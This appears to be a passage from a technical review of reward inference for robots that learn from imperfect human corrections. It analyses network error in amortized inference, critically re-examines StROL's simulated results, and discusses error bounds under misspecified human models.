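Statisticians have studied network error mostly in amortized inference, where one network is trained once on simulated data and then used on all future datasets. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* explains that the term comes from accounting, because repeated use gradually makes up for the initial computation spent on training. The main alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), runs a new calculation for each dataset to draw samples from the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data.

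*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, contrasts MCMC with neural networks. If an MCMC calculation converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality, so its only error is model error. A network given unfamiliar data can depart from that posterior, and its output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. A designer can at least reason about what a wrong assumption does to exact inference, as in the table above. Network error is much harder to predict because it depends on the architecture and the details of training.

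In theory, unfamiliar data need not cause any network error. The ideal rule for a given model gives the best response to each observation separately. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* points out that the same rule therefore minimizes the average loss no matter how often each observation occurs, as long as every one is possible. A perfect network would return 0.8u for a push of any size.

An actual network is trained on a limited number of examples and fits best where they are dense. In the one-weight example, 99.7% of training pushes lie between about −3.4 and 3.4, and fewer than one in 100,000 is beyond ±5. If a new person makes a push of 5, exact inference gives an estimate of 4. A network whose estimates stop rising at a push of 3.4 would give 2.7, and one whose slope increases to 1 beyond that point would give 4.3. Training would hardly distinguish between these two networks, because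 both match 0.8u on nearly every example. If the person's true weight is 5, the steeper network is, by luck, closer to the truth than exact inference is.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, warn that a network can behave erratically when given data unlike its training data. It does not reliably give either the answer for the nearest familiar data or a very uncertain answer. Their example is a network that infers the angle of a throw from the distance the ball travels. The simulator includes only a weak tailwind, so a strong gust can carry the ball further than any simulated throw. The prior allows only angles between 0 and 90 degrees, so a backward throw, which gives a negative distance, also matches no simulated throw. The first problem is a fault in the simulator and the second a fault in the prior, but in both cases the network has no examples from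 which to learn an answer.

### Simulation gaps

A simulation gap is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. In ordinary statistics, a model is usually called well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the real data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) explains that amortized inference needs a stricter standard, because the prior determines which settings appear often enough in training for the network to learn from them. The paper therefore compares the real data with everything that the prior and the simulator produce together. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) uses a similar definition.

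This kind of gap doesn't reliably predict mismatch cost, because both definitions concern only the observed data. In the one-weight example, the gap can be large while the mismatch cost is zero. Suppose the prior mean moves to 2 and people also have a bias of 0.5. The average push is then 2.5, more than two standard deviations from the training average. But the two parts of the systematic error cancel, and 0.8u is still the best possible rule, with an error of 0.20.

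The opposite case is worse. Suppose the prior mean moves to 2 and the bias is −2, so that people want the cup further from the pitcher but habitually pull it closer. Their pushes have mean 0 and variance 1.25, exactly as in training, so there is no simulation gap and no test on the pushes alone could reveal a problem. But the squared error is 4.20, of which 4.00 comes from the mismatch. All of that 4.00 is model error, because the network was trained on pushes with the same distribution.

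### Measuring network error

To measure network error, researchers need a problem that they can also solve by exact inference. Schmitt and colleagues began by having a network infer the two means of a normal distribution from 100 observations, a problem much like the one-weight example. The prior carries no more weight than a single observation, so a wrong prior should hardly affect the answer. Yet the network's estimates moved further from the exact ones as the simulated data came from priors further from the training prior, so the problem lay mainly in the network.

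The effect of a change in the noise depended on the network's design. The network first compresses the data into a few summary numbers, and two are enough for this problem. When Schmitt and colleagues allowed only two, changes in the noise did little damage, but with four the error grew. A plausible explanation is that two numbers could hold little besides the sample averages, while four left room for details that were harmless in training but misleading once the noise changed.

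Their test with the drift-diffusion model, which describes how people make quick choices between two options, is closer to reward learning. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk with a steady drift, and the person responds when it reaches a threshold. The model also includes a delay for everything other than deciding, such as moving a finger. The network learned to infer five parameters from sets of reaction times: a drift and a threshold for each of two experimental conditions, and the delay.

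Schmitt and colleagues then simulated people who did not quite fit the model. In some datasets, 10% of the responses were fast guesses, as if the person were not paying attention. In others, 10% were very slow, as if the person's mind had wandered, and a third group of datasets contained both kinds. For 100 datasets of each type, they compared 4,000 samples from the network's posterior with 4,000 from MCMC. Both methods assumed the original model, with no guesses or lapses. They measured the distance between the two sets of samples using maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution.

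| Reaction times | Median distance from the MCMC posterior | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.56 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 1.44 to 3.40 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 10% fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 0.83 to 3.18 |

Fast guesses increased the distance more than tenfold. Slow responses roughly doubled it, with an interval that overlaps the one for clean data. The size of the network error therefore depended strongly on the kind of unexpected behaviour, with the proportion fixed at 10%. One possible reason is that, in the model, no response can be faster than the delay, so a single very fast guess forces the estimated delay down in exact inference. A network trained without such guesses would not necessarily lower its estimate in the same way.

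These distances don't measure model error, because MCMC used the same wrong model as the network. They also don't show which method was closer to the person's actual parameters. If a few careless guesses skewed the MCMC posterior, a network that was less affected by them could have been closer. The experiment does show that a network can agree closely with exact inference on the kind of data it was trained for, yet disagree badly when one response in ten is unusual. For a robot, the equivalent might be a person who sometimes bumps the arm by accident.

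Another of their experiments measured error against the true values. A network inferred 20 numbers describing the style of a handwritten digit from a computer-generated image. It had trained on the digits 0 to 4, with the spread of styles cut in half. On images like those it had trained on, its root-mean-square error was 0.109. The error rose to 0.418 with a wider spread of styles, and was between 0.745 and 0.993 on the digits 5 to 9. A version that was also given the digit's identity had a similar error on familiar images (0.124) but more than twice the error on the wider spread of styles (0.896). These figures combine model error, network error and unavoidable error. Without a network trained on the wider spread for comparison, they don't show how much error the mismatch between training and test images added.

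Network error can also occur when there is no mismatch. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) uses the term representation gap for systematic differences from the exact posterior that remain because simulations, computing power and time are limited. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) give a clear example in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. Their networks estimated 20 regression coefficients from 10 to 30 observations. The true coefficient vector in each task came from a fixed list, which was the same for training and test tasks.

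With a list of five vectors, the simpler of the two networks had a squared error of 0.25, against 5.03 for ridge regression. Ridge regression is a standard method that fits each task separately and needs no training. With 50 vectors, the network's error was 6.24 and ridge regression's was 4.82. The vectors were so far apart that exact inference would almost always have picked the right one, so nearly all of the 6.24 was network error. A more elaborate, transformer-based network had an error of 2.37. A learned rule can therefore do worse than an untrained one even on its own training population, if that population is too varied for the network to learn.

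Shreshtth and colleagues also changed the noise. The transformer's error rose from 1.72 with normal noise to 3.36 with lopsided, two-peaked noise. The paper doesn't report the error of exact inference or of a network retrained on the two-peaked noise, so it is unclear how much of the increase better training data could have prevented. Tripling the standard deviation of the normal noise did not raise the error, which was 1.56. This suggests that much of the original 1.72 came from the network and not from the noise.

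## How much accuracy is lost when noise, bias and the prior are changed in simulation?

Mehta and colleagues trained StROL on one simulated population for each of two tasks, then tested it on other populations with less noise, with much more noise and bias, or with a different prior. StROL was clearly the most accurate rule for simulated people like those in training. For very different people, it remained significantly more accurate than the other rules in only one of four tests, although the untrained rules also got worse in most of those tests.

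### The two simulated tasks

In the driving task, called Highway, two cars start in the left lane of a two-lane road, with the robot car in front. To avoid a collision, the robot car has to estimate what the driver behind it wants. It uses three features: the distance between the cars, the robot car's speed, and the human car's heading, which indicates a lane change. The training prior has two peaks. Drivers near one peak want to change lanes and overtake, and don't care about distance. Drivers near the other want to stay in their lane at a minimum distance until the robot car moves over. Each rule is tested on 250 simulated drivers and scored by its parameter error.

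In the other task, called Robot, a simulated person corrects a robot arm near a cup and a plate. The features are the distances from the end of the arm to the two objects. People near one peak of the prior want the arm to reach the plate and avoid the cup, and people near the other want the reverse. The person corrects the arm for five timesteps, and after each correction the robot updates its estimate and plans a new path. The score is regret, averaged over 100 simulated people.

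The robot's first estimate in both tasks is the mean of the prior. When the prior has two peaks, the mean lies between them, so few people have weights close to it. The paper calls the training noise (10% of the largest possible action in Highway, 25% in Robot) a variance, but a percentage of an action only makes sense as a standard deviation. Anyone repeating the test would need to find out which was used.

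### The four other rules

Three of the rules that Mehta and colleagues compared with StROL involve no training. Two of them are the gradient rule and the one-at-a-time rule of Losey and colleagues, which filters out some accidental changes but slows learning when several weights are wrong.

The third untrained rule, MOF ("misspecified objective functions"), ignores actions that don't match any of the robot's features. In the Robot task, for instance, the robot would learn nothing from a push that hardly changes the distance to either object. Ngui and colleagues explain that Bobu and colleagues devised MOF to deal with people who try to teach a feature the robot doesn't have. That problem can't arise in these simulations, because Mehta and colleagues gave every rule all the features. MOF therefore only filters out clumsy actions, and they warn that with very noisy people it might filter out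 nearly everything and leave the estimate where it started.

The remaining rule, called end-to-end, is StROL without its hand-written part. A network with the same architecture as StROL's correction term learns the whole update from the same kind of simulated people.

### Results

VT-Collab published the scores on its code page. The first table gives parameter error in Highway.

| Rule | As in training (10% noise, no bias) | No noise, no bias | 50% noise, 50% bias | Uniform prior |
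|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 ± 0.36 | 0.55 ± 0.36 | 1.18 ± 0.48 | 1.07 ± 0.43 |
| One at a time | 0.51 ± 0.37 | 0.53 ± 0.35 | 1.18 ± 0.41 | 1.1 ± 0.45 |
| MOF | 0.58 ± 0.36 | 0.56 ± 0.37 | 1.08 ± 0.48 | 1.01 ± 0.42 |
| End-to-end | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 1.18 ± 0.6 | 0.98 ± 0.4 |
| StROL | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 1.09 ± 0.6 | 0.10 ± 0.42 (probably a misprint) |

The second gives regret in Robot.

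| Rule | As in training (25% noise, no bias) | No noise, no bias | 50% noise, 50% bias | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 ± 0.37 | 0.10 ± 0.26 | 0.77 ± 0.84 | 0.17 ± 0.47 |
| One at a time | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.14 ± 0.33 | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.18 ± 0.50 |
| MOF | 0.12 ± 0.29 | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.59 | 0.18 ± 0.46 |
| End-to-end | 3.69 ± 0.89 | 3.86 ± 0.95 | 3.25 ± 1.36 | 1.12 ± 0.49 |
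| StROL | 0.001 ± 0.004 | 0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.83 | 0.12 ± 0.34 |

The figures after the ± signs must be standard deviations across runs, because the paper reports that StROL's lead of 0.28 over the gradient rule in the first column of Highway is significant. That lead could not be significant if the figures were standard errors of the mean.

When people behave as in training, or without any noise, StROL significantly outperforms every other rule in both tasks. In Highway, its errors also vary much less than those of the gradient rule, which does well for some drivers and badly for others. The standard deviation is 0.06 for StROL and 0.36 for the gradient rule.

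Removing the noise hardly changes the Highway errors. The gradient rule's error is still 0.55, so most of it must have another source. The weight on the robot car's speed may be one. The gradient rule compares the next state with and without the driver's action, and the driver behind can't change the robot car's speed within one timestep. If the code follows the paper's formula, the gradient rule never updates that weight. StROL's network can, because drivers in the training population who change lanes also have a preference about speed. Part of StROL's lead may therefore come from having learned which preferences go together in the training prior, rather than from handling imperfect actions better.

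The end-to-end network comes second in Highway but fails in Robot, where its regret is several times that of any other rule in every test. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a lane change is enough to reveal what a driver wants, whereas the meaning of a push on the arm also depends on where the arm is. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the five rules differ when the same simulated people use all of them, gives an F statistic of 1287.1 for Robot and 32.1 for Highway. Most of the Robot figure must come from the end-to-end network, so judging whether StROL is better than the untrained rules requires comparing pairs of rules.

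### More noise and bias

In the hardest test of clumsy behaviour, the noise and the bias are each 50% of the largest action. StROL's error in Highway rises from 0.31 to 1.09, and the gradient rule's from 0.59 to 1.18. StROL loses more accuracy than any other rule, and its lead over the gradient rule shrinks from 0.28 to 0.09, which is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). MOF has the lowest mean error, at 1.08, despite the warning that it might not learn from very noisy people. StROL's error also varies more, with a standard deviation ten times as large as in training.

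It isn't clear that any of the rules is learning in this test. An estimate that stayed at the mean of the prior would have an error of roughly half the distance between the two peaks, whoever the driver was. The table doesn't include this baseline, so an error of 1.1 might be better or worse than ignoring the driver.

StROL performs much better in Robot. Its regret rises from 0.001 to 0.16, while the gradient rule's rises from 0.18 to 0.77, and StROL's regret is significantly lower than every other rule's. StROL's regret grows by far the largest factor of the five, but this factor means little because the starting value is almost zero. Without any training, the one-at-a-time rule and MOF reach regrets of 0.44 and 0.47, which is about half of StROL's improvement over the gradient rule.

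StROL's mean of 0.16 hides a few serious failures. Regret can't be negative, so a standard deviation five times the mean is possible only if a small number of runs account for most of the total. If every run had either no regret or the same large regret r, the two figures would require

r = (0.83² + 0.16²) / 0.16 ≈ 4.5

in about 4% of runs. A regret of 4.5 is worse than the end-to-end network's average. The same calculation for the gradient rule gives a regret of 1.7 in 46% of runs. The real distributions are surely less tidy, but they must differ in this direction. StROL gives nearly everyone what they want and fails badly with a few people, and the gradient rule makes smaller mistakes with many more.

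A plausible reason for StROL's success in Robot is that the two peaks of the prior are opposites. The network only has to distinguish two preferences, and even a clumsy push can often show which one the person has. Suppose the ideal push is +1 for one kind of person and −1 for the other, and everyone's pushes have a bias of +0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. People of the first kind push the wrong way about once in 700 pushes. People of the second kind do so 16% of the time, because the bias is in the opposite direction to their ideal push. A rule that needed only the direction of the push would be right for most people on most pushes, whereas the gradient rule also uses the size of every push as if the person intended it.

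The noise also rises fivefold between training and testing in Highway, from 10% to 50%, but only doubles in Robot, where StROL's network had already trained on quite clumsy people. The better result in Robot could come from the task, the score or the noisier training, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

### A uniform prior

The other kind of test draws people's weights from a uniform distribution instead of one with two peaks. StROL's regret in Robot rises from 0.001 to 0.12, while the gradient rule's barely changes, from 0.18 to 0.17. StROL still has the lowest mean regret, but it does not differ significantly from the gradient rule (p = 0.40), the one-at-a-time rule (p = 0.30) or MOF (p = 0.31).

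For Highway, the code page lists StROL's error under the uniform prior as 0.10, which would be a third of its error in training and a tenth of the other rules' errors. With 250 drivers and a standard deviation of 0.42, a gap that wide would be highly significant, yet according to the paper's text all the rules perform similarly under the unexpected prior. In Mehta and colleagues' own copy of the manuscript, the figure for this test has an error axis labelled up to 1.0, which fits the other four entries. The 0.10 is most likely an error of about 1.0 with a misplaced decimal point, so it is not good evidence that StROL copes well with prior shift.

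The Highway p-value for the difference between StROL and the end-to-end network at 50% noise and bias is also hard to reconcile with the table. The paper gives p = 0.80, with errors of 1.09 for StROL and 1.18 for the network. With the standard deviations reported, a paired test on 250 drivers could not give a p-value much above 0.3, whatever the correlation between the two rules' errors. Either the p-value includes a correction for multiple comparisons, or one of the published numbers is wrong. The paper gives no p-value for the one-at-a-time rule in this test, although its mean error is the same as the gradient rule's.

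An error of about 1.0 would mean StROL lost as much accuracy under the uniform prior as under heavy noise and bias. But the gradient rule's error also rises, from 0.59 to 1.07, even though no one trained it on the two-peaked prior. In the one-weight example of the last section, prior shift didn't affect the untrained rule because an ideal push could move the estimate anywhere in one step. The Highway rules evidently can't do this, so their errors depend on how far people's weights are from the robot's first estimate. Some of StROL's increase probably has the same cause.

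Regret is also hard to compare across the two priors, because changing the prior changes how much regret a wrong estimate can cause. Everybody near the two peaks strongly wants one object and strongly wants to avoid the other. A uniform prior also includes people who mildly prefer the plate or who want both objects, and a bad path may cause them little regret. The end-to-end network's regret falls from 3.69 to 1.12 when the prior changes, although it's the worst rule in both cases. If it falls because mistakes matter less under the uniform prior, then the gradient rule became less accurate even though its regret stayed at 0.17 or 0.18, and StROL lost more accuracy than its rise in regret to 0.12 suggests. Dividing each person's regret by the regret of a robot that never learns would make the two tests easier to compare.

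### Training without an informative prior

VT-Collab tested StROL with a uniform training prior on the Robot task. The simulated people in training had a constant bias of 25% of the largest action, and those in the test had the same bias plus noise set at 25%. StROL had lower regret, and VT-Collab concludes from this that it's useful without a known prior as long as the designer partly knows how people act.

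The condition about partial knowledge matters because StROL's network had already learned to correct the bias used in the test, and only the noise was new. The test therefore doesn't show that StROL can cope with an unexpected bias. The gradient rule, the one-at-a-time rule and MOF had no chance to learn the bias. In the one-weight example, the best rule for biased people subtracts the bias from the push, and a correction term can learn something similar.

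Mehta and colleagues conclude from their simulations that StROL outperforms the other rules when it has either an accurate prior and an inaccurate human model, or no prior and an accurate human model. The first claim holds for Robot at 50% noise and bias but not for Highway, where the prior was equally accurate and StROL did no better than MOF. The second claim is based on the test with the known 25% bias.

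### What the design leaves open

Noise and bias rise together, so their effects can't be separated, even though they may need different remedies. In the one-weight example, doubling the noise raises the learned rule's squared error from 0.20 to 0.68, and so does adding a bias of about 0.87 with the noise unchanged. Retraining on the new people would remove all of the increase from the bias but only 0.18 of the 0.48 from the noise. Better training data could therefore prevent StROL's fall in Highway if it came mostly from bias, but perhaps little could prevent it if it came mostly from noise.

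Theory also gives reasons to separate the two. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a robot that learns from demonstrations but assumes the wrong level of Boltzmann noise. This mistake only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, the ratio of the person's true rationality coefficient to the assumed one. If the person in the cup example were half as rational as the robot assumed, ideal inference would return (0.25, −0.05) instead of (0.5, −0.1). The parameter error would be 0.25, but a robot that planned the best path for those weights would have no regret. When the demonstrator is instead slightly wrong about the objective, the paper finds an error that remains however many demonstrations the robot receives. These results are for Boltzmann noise, not StROL's normally distributed deviations, but they show that a score based on parameter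 error, as in Highway, can get worse when the noise changes even if regret does not.

Real clumsiness doesn't divide neatly into noise and bias either. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) summarizes research on human movement for people who control robots remotely. Larger and faster movements are noisier than small ones, and the errors drift smoothly over time. StROL's simulated people have the same noise for a nudge and a shove, and Mehta and colleagues add a normally distributed deviation to each action without modelling any drift. The drift matters when there are only five corrections. If the noise has variance s² and any two corrections have correlation ρ, their average has variance

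s²(1 + 4ρ)/5

With independent noise this is 0.2s², so averaging helps a lot. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.84s², and the noise behaves almost like a bias that differs from one session to the next.

The design also can't isolate the error caused by the mismatch between training and test populations. To measure that, Mehta and colleagues would have needed to train another copy of StROL on each test population and compare it with the original. Training took about ten minutes for Robot, so this would have been quick. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether StROL's error of 1.09 in Highway is close to the best that any rule of its kind could achieve with such clumsy drivers.

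A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two rules are equally good. This matters for the paper's second hypothesis, that StROL will be better than or comparable to the other rules when people act unexpectedly. Only a result in which StROL was significantly worse would count against that hypothesis, and a small or noisy experiment seldom produces one. For Robot under the uniform prior, I calculated a 95% confidence interval for StROL's regret minus the gradient rule's from the means and standard deviations. It runs from about −0.17 to 0.07, if the two sets of runs are independent, so StROL's regret could be a small fraction of the gradient rule's or over a third larger. If the true difference is the observed 0.05, an experiment would need about 1,000 simulated teachers, not 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The evidence for equality is better in Highway at 50% noise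 and bias, where errors are about 1.1 and the interval for StROL's error minus MOF's is about −0.09 to 0.11.

### Who counts as an ideal teacher

Noise and bias are deviations from an ideal action, so the results depend on which action counts as ideal. In the paper, the ideal action is the push that best teaches the gradient rule. In the code for the Robot test, according to VT-Collab, the simulated human instead picks the action that is optimal for the reward, and the program then adds noise and bias.

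In the cup example, suppose the robot's distance weight is 0.2 and height doesn't matter. An ideal teacher whose true weight is 0.5 moves the cup away by 0.3, and one whose weight is 0.9 moves it by 0.7. Both stop pushing once the robot has the right weight. A person who instead picks the best action for the reward moves the cup as far from the pitcher as a single push can, whether their weight is 0.5 or 0.9, and does the same at the next timestep. The gradient rule therefore produces the same estimate for both weights and keeps raising it with every push.

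This could explain why the gradient rule has a regret of 0.10 in Robot even when people have no noise and no bias. These people push in the way that best gets them what they want, which isn't necessarily the way that best teaches the gradient rule. A trained network has less difficulty because it can learn from examples what such pushes mean, and with a two-peaked prior the direction of a push is nearly enough to infer the person's weights. The Highway drivers may be similar to these people, since both cars in the paper choose their actions with a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of the plan.

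VT-Collab's testing instructions describe the reward-optimal human. If the training program used the paper's definition instead, then even the simulated people in the "as in training" column behave differently from those the network learned from, and StROL's regret of 0.001 in that column is more impressive than it looks. If both programs used the reward-optimal human, part of StROL's lead comes from training on a kind of person the gradient rule was not designed for.

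### Later simulations

Nobody seems to have repeated StROL's tests. In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues cited StROL as a rule more robust to noisy and suboptimal feedback, but their experiments compared ways to learn new features and didn't include it.

Other researchers have tested different methods in better-controlled simulations. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward function from several kinds of feedback at once, including comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. It assumes a different formula for how people give each kind. For stops, the chance that the person intervenes grows with the mistakes the robot has made so far, at a rate that depends on how unforgiving the person is. In an appendix, Baur and colleagues make the simulated person's noise and stopping behaviour differ from what these formulas assume, first one at a time and then together. The same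 approach would have separated noise from bias in StROL's tests. However, MAVRL's network fits the feedback it receives instead of training on people with known rewards, so a mismatch affects it through the assumed formulas and not through a training population.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) addresses devices such as exoskeletons, which must learn what outcomes a user values by asking which of two settings felt better. Its tests vary the noise separately from the kind of reward function the user has, and include users whose reward functions belong to a different mathematical family from the one the method assumes. To handle unequal stakes, the test questions are split into four groups according to how much better one option is by the user's true reward. Each group counts equally in the overall score, so a run of easy questions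 can't make a method look accurate. But the method starts afresh with each user and has no training population, so these tests can't provide the missing figure for how much accuracy StROL loses to mismatch.

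## Which mistakes about human behaviour distort the inferred reward most?

A smaller learning rate can average out the noise in a person's corrections, but it can't remove a bias. Suppose each correction points at θ* + n instead of θ*, where n has mean b, the bias, and variance s², the noise. With a single reward weight, the online update becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α(θ* + n − θ(t))

and the error e = θ* − θ follows

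e(t+1) = (1 − α)e(t) − αn

If α is between 0 and 2, the starting estimate matters less after every push, and the error settles into a steady pattern. Its mean m then satisfies m = (1 − α)m − αb, which gives m = −b. If the noise in one push is independent of the noise in the next, the variance V satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + α²s², which gives

V = αs²/(2 − α)

The learning rate affects the variance but not the mean. In the cup example, the person wants a height weight of −0.1. Say their habit of lifting the cup adds a bias of 0.2 to each correction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

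| Learning rate α | Mean error | Standard deviation of the error | Influence of the first estimate after five pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 59% |

With any of these learning rates, the height weight settles around 0.1. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 cuts the scatter to about a quarter but slows learning. After five pushes, the estimate would still depend more on its starting point than on the person's pushes, and five is all the simulated people made in StROL's robot-arm test. If the learning rate were 1/t on push t, the estimate would be the plain average of all the corrections. Its variance, s²/t, would shrink towards zero, but its mean error would still be −b.

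Many biases vary with the situation. A short-sighted person, for instance, makes mistakes only when long-term consequences matter. To compare such biases, we need a general measure of how far people's behaviour departs from what the robot assumes.

### How far a small modelling error can mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(u | θ) be the probability that a real person with weights θ takes action u, and q(u | θ) the probability that the robot's model assigns to it. The divergence at the true weights is

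D = E[log p(u | θ*) − log q(u | θ*)]

where the average runs over the situations the person gets into and the actions they take there. It is zero if the model is exactly right. The robot chooses the weights θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable under q.

Their first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose weights the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights. This holds even if the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is tiny in every situation and for every possible θ.

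In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. This person has θ near 0, but also has a fixation that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more probable than the model predicts. If the robot sees this person pick 1, it infers that θ is close to 1.

The robot is very unlikely to see that choice. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number from it about three times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.006. Hong and colleagues require the observed actions to be the person's most likely ones, but with continuous actions this only means that no other point has a higher probability density. They consider the construction unlikely in practice because it places the person's bias at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe.

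Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of an action's probability must have a single peak and curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ* is the set of weights that the correct model would infer from the same data, so the bound covers error from using the wrong model but not error from having little data. It also limits parameter error, not regret. Hong and colleagues point out that performance can't be bounded in this way without knowing where the robot will work, since some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

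Log-concavity rules out a person who starts to prefer an action as θ rises, stops, and then prefers it again. This natural-sounding assumption fails even in a maze of nine squares, where going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

### Checking the bound on a constant bias

Suppose a person's pushes have a normal distribution with mean θ* + b and variance s², and the robot's model leaves out b. The divergence is b²/(2s²) and the curvature c is 1/s², so the bound is

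2s² × b²/(2s²) = b²

With plenty of data, the robot's estimate is the average push, θ* + b. Its squared error is b², so the bound is exact.

This example also exposes a gap in the published proof. The last step drops a term on the grounds that it is a KL divergence and can't be negative, but here the term equals −b²/(2s²). With unlimited data there is another way to prove the bound. Since θ̃ maximizes the expected log-probability under q, log-concavity gives

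(c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ E[log q(u | θ̃)] − E[log q(u | θ*)]

The right side equals D minus the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model at θ̃. This divergence is never negative, so the right side is at most D.

For this argument to work, only the robot's model has to be log-concave, and the real person can behave in any way. The designer can therefore make sure the condition holds. Boltzmann rationality with a linear reward satisfies it if people choose from a fixed set of options with different features and the weights are bounded.

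But the guarantee is much weaker if the robot assumes people hardly ever make mistakes, because the constant c can then be very small. For the person who either leaves the arm alone or pushes the cup 0.3 further from the pitcher, if the robot assumes a rationality coefficient β of 10, c is at most 1.34 for the distance weight and the factor 2/c is at least 1.5. With β = 50, c is at most 0.12 and the factor is at least 16.

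Two modelling errors with the same divergence can also have very different effects. Suppose the person has no bias but twice the noise that the model assumes. The divergence is 0.81, and the bound allows a squared error of up to 1.61s². But the average push is still θ*, so the error shrinks to zero as the data grows. A bias of 1.27s has the same divergence and causes the full squared error of 1.61s², however much data there is.

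A smaller divergence lowers the bound on the error in the inferred reward, but the actual error can still grow. Suppose the designer corrects the noise level in the last example but introduces a mistaken bias of s. The divergence falls from 0.81 to 0.125, yet the squared error rises from zero to s². The bound therefore does not imply Hong and colleagues' conclusion that, under their assumptions, refining the human model will monotonically improve the inferred reward. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

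### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two familiar biases. In the first, people are wrong about what their actions will do. Let Δ be the largest total difference between the probabilities they assign to the possible next states and the true probabilities. Then

D ≤ 2|A|RΔ/(1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. In the second, the person uses a discount factor γ_p while the robot assumes γ_r:

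D ≤ 2|A|R|γ_r − γ_p| / ((1 − γ_r)(1 − γ_p))

Both limits grow in proportion to the bias, but they are too loose to predict the size of the error. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the first limit is 75,000Δ.

Hong and colleagues ran experiments in three mazes of 8 by 4 squares, where a distant goal was worth 3 and a nearer waypoint was worth 1. Lava squares trapped anyone who stepped on them, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The robot was given everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and so headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint.

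For both biases, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence. False beliefs about slipping increased the error much faster in one maze than in the other two, but they also increased the divergence faster there. The size of a false belief is therefore a poor predictor of the reward error, because the same belief changes people's behaviour more in some places than in others.

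The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad with continuous thrust. The robot had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations. One kind of simulated player misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power produces, and another had not finished learning the game.

They then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls, and trained one network to imitate all ten. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The network stood in for the human player, and the robot's model was a mixture of this network and a nearly optimal player. As the network's share grew, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

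The last model in that series is the same network that produced the behaviour, so the error was bound to end up small. The experiment does show that the error fell along the series without sudden jumps. But a designer who improves a model by studying people may not follow such a direct path, and a network that imitates ten people at once hides any differences between them.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

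The bound depends on the divergence at the person's true weights, which the designer doesn't know. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching people can't reveal it. Even if a robot knew what a person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit that behaviour, given a strange enough planner. They combine this result with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret could be at least half of the worst possible.

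The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. For a person who keeps the cup low, three explanations take little more than a description of the behaviour itself:

- The person has no preferences, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
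- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it.

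Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a preference from its opposite, and this result doesn't depend on the unproven step. Someone who wants the cup low can instead be described as wanting it high and always doing the reverse, which takes only two more minus signs.

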